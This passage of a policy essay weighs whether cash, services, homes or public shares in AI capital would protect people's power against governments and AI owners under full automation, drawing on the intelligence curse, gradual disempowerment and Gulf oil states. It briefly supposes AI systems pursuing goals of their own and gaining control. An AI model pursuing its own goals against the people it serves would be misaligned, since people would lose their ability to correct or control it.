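Similar ties exist today. Howard and Mathur note that live-in domestic staff and farm workers in poorer countries often depend on employers for housing, and that informal workers may rely on them for loans, so a modest cash payment may not be enough to let them leave. A public home or a voucher avoids this problem if the person keeps it after quitting. American tax law, by contrast, makes workers more dependent on their employers by subsidising employer health insurance, and a worker who quits usually has to pay the whole premium herself to keep it.

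## Whether a guarantee gives people power over governments and AI owners

A guarantee that lets someone refuse a bad job gives her some power over her employer, but it may give her none over the government that provides it or the AI companies whose taxes fund it. Governments have so far had practical reasons to keep their people healthy, educated and reasonably content, and AI could weaken those reasons.

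### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI that can replace most human labour, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after people out of self-interest, because people earn them money through taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling.

A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company that badly needs programmers gives them high pay and free meals. People with an education, legal rights and money of their own can then demand more.

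Some governments get their money from the ground instead. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from a natural resource a "rentier state". Its government has less reason to invest in its citizens, because it doesn't need them to be productive. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, though nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. (This example is weaker than it looks. Untapped minerals earn nothing, and war explains much of Congo's poverty.)

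Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital to develop, is controlled by a few organisations, and could fund a state without much help from the population. Drago and Laine expect AI's effects to be worse than oil's, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would get nothing back from educating future workers. It could also use AI surveillance and armed drones to stop a revolt. People would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Competition would also discourage generosity, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a UBI might fall behind countries that didn't.

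Governments would lose their need for workers gradually. Suppose a government taxes wages at 37% and income from capital at 20%, roughly the European rates. When labour receives 60% of national income, wages provide about 74% of the revenue from these two taxes. In the extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, labour receives 45% of national income, and wages still provide 60% of the revenue. Capital provides more than wages only when labour's share falls below about 35%.

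Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries' sources of revenue to start resembling those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

People whose work is automated can still vote, however. In a working democracy, a politician who cut a payment that most voters lived on would expect to lose the next election. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine doubt that many other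 countries could build such institutions in time.

### When the government becomes the paymaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if elections continue and nobody plans to take it from them. Governments respond to people partly because of voting, and partly because they depend on people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a judge can decline to apply a cruel rule. If AI did this work, people would still vote, but politicians would lose less by ignoring them.

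Redistribution could worsen the imbalance of power. A government that hands out the wealth AI produces relies less on its citizens' taxes. It also gains economic leverage over them, because they need its payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. The same would be true if the government handed out food or housing instead of money.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) makes a similar point about cash in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*. She argues that a government that feels it can no longer afford everyone can "just cut off the spigot", and that tyrants see people whom nobody depends on as expendable. She would rather raise minimum wages and enforce decent working conditions. Those measures keep people needed only while employers want their labour, so they suit partial automation better than full automation.

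In the most extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A cash guarantee might then not cover necessities, even in a very rich economy. An in-kind guarantee would avoid this only if the government set aside the land and energy to supply it, against the wishes of the businesses that paid its taxes.

Critics question how far this process would go. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power to a small group of owners, executives and officials. It argues that this group would probably keep control unless AI systems pursued goals of their own. Even so, losing power to that group would be bad enough for someone living on a guarantee. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted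 while people lose influence. Voters who noticed this happening might not allow it.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states offer a partial test because their governments have long had money that did not come from their citizens' work. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two that had similar resource income per person and had each been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s.

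| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Early deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Early deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which didn't produce much oil until the 1990s. But its death rate was still above the regional average after 15 years of large oil revenues, most of which went to the president's circle.

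Oman's first oil ruler was no more generous. In 1968 Sultan Said allocated 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

By then, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. When a second group attacked army targets in the north in 1970, Qaboos deposed his father, Said, with British support. Qaboos believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Military spending also grew, since oil revenue could pay for both.

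Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers provide generous welfare when an organised movement threatens to replace them, because welfare can win over the movement's supporters. It is less effective against separatists, who want their own state, and rulers without oil may be unable to afford it. They tested this worldwide, comparing each threatened country with a weighted mix of unthreatened ones that had followed similar trends. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat began, and access to healthcare and basic education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil or facing separatists.

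The enrolment result comes from only nine threatened oil states, and the overall pattern is clear only for left-wing movements. Threats don't arise at random, so something else about these countries might explain part of the improvement. Welfare let rulers reduce discontent without giving up control, and Eibl and Hertog found that repression also increased after threats of every kind.

This is evidence against the idea that a government that doesn't need its people's work will always neglect them. It supports Drago and Laine's other claim, that people get more when rulers fear them. They reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can later return to repression, but that hasn't happened in Oman. The left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the state still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare tends to last because taking it away would give opponents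 a reason to unite.

Drago and Laine's stronger reply is that AI could let a ruler detect and defeat almost any uprising. Qaboos still needed thousands of soldiers whose families used the new clinics, and no oil state has yet had an army that didn't need people.

### Saudi Arabia's move from cheap fuel to cash

Saudi Arabia kept energy prices below world levels for decades, according to the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC. Richer households gained most from the low prices. Arab News' *Blow of higher utility bills softened for low-income Saudis* cites a government document estimating that the lower-income 40% of the population got about 30% of the energy subsidies.

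In December 2017 the Saudi cabinet approved higher fuel and electricity prices along with monthly cash payments for low- and middle-income citizens, as Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Set to Start Cash Transfers to Cushion Reform Blow* (2017) reported. The scheme, called the Citizen's Account, still runs. In November 2026 it paid 3 billion riyals to over 9.9 million people, an average of 1,469 riyals (about $390) per household, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24.

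Replacing cheap fuel with cash changed who benefited. Cheap fuel helped anyone who bought it, including 11 million foreigners who made up a third of the population, according to *The social dimensions of Saudi Vision 2030* (2017). The cash was for citizens. Many of the foreigners did essential work, but being economically useful was not enough to qualify them for it.

Neither cheap fuel nor cash payments gave Saudi citizens much say over the benefit. The government set the price of fuel, and it decides how long the payments continue. On 25 November 2026, the king extended them for another year, to the end of 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Orders One-Year Extension of Citizen Account Program* (2026). Moerenhout's *Harnessing Social Safety in a Context of Changing Social Interactions* (2017) describes how Gulf governments have long offered public jobs and cheap goods in exchange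 for acceptance of their rule. He thinks cash fits the same bargain.

People's ability to organise seems to matter more than the form of the benefit. Moerenhout notes that most Gulf governments had recently raised energy prices from a very low base without compensating households, and met little opposition. Resistance was particularly strong in Kuwait, where parliament and the unions are more powerful than elsewhere in the Gulf. Kuwait could also more easily afford to keep its subsidies, so politics may not fully explain the difference.

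Unlike cheap fuel or cash, services can give people abilities that a government cannot take away. Former pupils can still read after the government closes their school. Sultan Said feared schools for roughly this reason, though Eibl and Hertog cite research showing that rulers have also used schooling to teach obedience.

### What pensioners show

Trammell and Ho answer such fears by pointing out that rich countries already support pensioners and disabled people. They explain that a rich person who evades tax faces a legal system that everybody else's taxes pay for, and that others keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. In principle, this arrangement could keep funding such support after labour lost its value.

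Pensioners have advantages that a 25-year-old whom nobody has ever hired would lack. Most have worked and paid contributions, so other people think they have earned their pensions. Without pensions, their children would have to support them. Pensioners also vote in large numbers.

Adults who have been disabled since childhood are a better comparison, because many have never had a job. Rich countries support them too, which counts in Trammell and Ho's favour. But they are a small minority, and anyone could become disabled or have a disabled child. Poor American families with children, by contrast, lost most of their cash welfare after 1996, while pensions kept their value.

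If AI put most people out of work, recipients would be a majority of voters, an advantage today's poor don't have. But the taxpayers might be a handful of companies, which could threaten to leave together more easily than millions of taxpayers could agree to stop paying.

Trammell and Ho recognise the danger of relying on cooperation among the rich. They imagine a world in which each robot owner gives money to the public every year because the others would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but a shock or a new deal between the owners could end it. UBI is safer because laws and votes support it, but its security depends on how secure those laws and votes are.

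### Owning the machines

People who share these worries often want the public to own the machines. In this view, ownership matters more than whether the guarantee comes as cash or services.

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Under UBI, citizens can influence AI companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund also votes as a shareholder, and it keeps collecting dividends if a company moves abroad. UBC gives people their own shares, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

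In the most extreme version, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and could shut it down with a "kill switch". This would replace the lost power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly, but they include it to show how far control could go. A government with an automated army could presumably remove the switches.

Growiec and colleagues argue that under full automation, nearly all income would go to the owners of chips and robots, so only policies that reach this capital, or the income from it, would do much to reduce inequality. A tax on the use of AI software would raise less and less revenue relative to the size of the economy as software's share of income shrank.

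This does not show that people have to own the capital, since a tax can give them the same income. Suppose one person in a group of five owns every machine and receives $500,000 a year, while the others get nothing. If the government taxes this income at 40% and divides the revenue equally among all five, the owner has $340,000 and everyone else has $40,000. Dividing 40% of the shares equally among all five would produce the same incomes.

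The two policies divide control differently. Under the tax, the original owner keeps every vote. After the share handout, she still has 68% of the votes and the other four have 32% between them. Those four would get a majority only if the government divided more than 62.5% of the shares. A modest UBC could therefore provide a good income while leaving the same person in charge.

Another advantage of UBC is that its value rises with the capital stock. A UBI has to be indexed, and Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for UBI payments to grow more slowly than their profits.

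They also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues (2026) to cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find it harder to avoid a charge they had to pay before building anything, but the machines would still belong to a few owners.

Sam Altman suggested in a 2024 podcast that people might instead receive a share of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. A fixed amount of computing power would lose value as chips improved, but a fixed percentage of the total would not. The company running the data centre could refuse to honour either kind of entitlement.

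A government could also pay a UBI and let people decide whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons to provide the shares directly. People might save too little, because they are used to being able to work. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who wouldn't have bought shares, from a few very powerful owners. A large fund can also make investments that small savers can't, such as stakes in private AI companies.

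### How people could lose their shares

People who are short of money may sell their shares cheaply. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them for very little. Similarly, some buyers of British council flats later sold them to landlords. Growiec and colleagues therefore want UBC holdings to be non-transferable, so that nobody can sell their own or buy up other people's. That protects the income, but a family then can't sell shares to pay for an operation or to move abroad.

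Companies can also dilute a public stake. Suppose citizens hold 100 million of a company's 1 billion shares, or 10%. If the company issues another billion shares to its founders, the citizens' stake falls to 5% and their share of the votes halves. If the founders paid less than the shares were worth, the citizens also lose money. The company could also put its next AI model in a new firm in which the public has no stake. Good company law can prevent some of this, but then people depend on the courts and on whoever writes the law.

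Governments can take the assets even when people hold them in accounts in their own names, as savers did in Argentina and Hungary. In 2008 Argentina's congress approved the transfer of nearly $30 billion of private pension savings to the state about a month after the president proposed it. Two years later, Hungary pressed people to hand over their private pension savings by threatening their future state pensions, and nearly all of them did. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that states can seize property.

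A public wealth fund is vulnerable in a different way, because politicians may cut its payments without touching the capital, as they did with Alaska's dividend. But the capital is still there if voters later elect a government that wants to restore the payments.

Getting the shares may be the hardest part. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have followed wars, revolutions, state collapse or plagues, and almost never peaceful political choice. They also doubt that governments would extend a UBI to non-citizens, which would leave out people in countries with no AI industry. A public fund in such a country could help by buying foreign shares, as Norway's does, though foreign governments can freeze them.

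If Drago and Laine are right about incentives, a government is more likely to share ownership while it still relies on workers' taxes than after it stops needing them.

### How easily a government could withdraw each guarantee

A guarantee gives people more security if withdrawing it takes a long time and requires many people's cooperation. Their security also depends on what they would have left after a withdrawal, because people need food and somewhere to live while they protest. The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured these factors for a highly automated economy.

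| Guarantee | How soon it could stop | Who would have to cooperate | What people would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cash | The next payment | A minister and whoever runs the payment system | Any savings |
| Food deliveries or free energy | The next delivery or bill | The government and its suppliers | Any food or fuel in store |
| Schools and clinics with human staff | Months or years | Ministers, managers and thousands of staff | Their education and the people they met there |
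| The same services run by AI | Possibly a day | Whoever controls the software | Their education |
| A public home | Usually months | Officials, courts and bailiffs | Possessions, but not the home |
| A dividend from a public fund | The next payment | The government or legislature | A fund that a later government could use |
| Shares in their own names | Weeks, if the law changes quickly | Lawmakers, courts and whoever keeps the share register | Any dividends they have saved |
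| A home they own outright | Months or years | Lawmakers, courts and police, often one home at a time | Shelter and a place to meet until eviction |

Cash is easy to withdraw, and goods aren't always harder to withdraw, as the lapse in American food benefits in November 2025 showed. Human staff make a service harder to close because they can object, strike or keep working without permission. Replacing them with AI would save money but remove some of that protection.

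People's power also depends on whether the government can stop payments to individuals. A government that can stop one protester's payment may deter others from protesting, whereas one that has to cut everybody's payment at once creates millions of opponents with the same complaint. Requiring a court order to stop an individual's payment would therefore protect people's freedom to organise, as long as officials obeyed the courts.

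### Would a home or solar panels protect people better?

A home or a set of solar panels that people already own probably protects them better than a monthly payment of the same value. This is an inference, since no study has compared the two under heavy automation. The nearest evidence is from Brazil, where families given their own water cisterns asked politicians for fewer favours.

Suppose a family needs $3,000 a month and has $6,000 in savings. If the government stops its payments, the savings last two months. If the family owned its home and produced most of its electricity, it might need only $1,800 a month, and the same savings would last more than three months. The extra time could let the family join a long protest or wait for a court to restore the payments.

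This independence has limits, because owners still need food and medicine, and a government can take a home for unpaid property tax. Most rooftop solar systems shut down in a power cut unless they have a battery and the right equipment, and the manufacturer may also be able to disable them over the internet. A battery and controls that work offline would therefore add more security than extra panels.

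Owning these things also wouldn't let people put pressure on an AI company. A family with a secure home can hold out for longer, but the company loses nothing while the family holds out. To change the company's behaviour, people would still need votes, shares or a government willing to act for them.

A government that gave every adult a home today would have to build or buy more for people who grew up later and inherited nothing. Until they received one, they would need a monthly payment or a public tenancy, and would be as exposed to a hostile government as anyone living on a guarantee.
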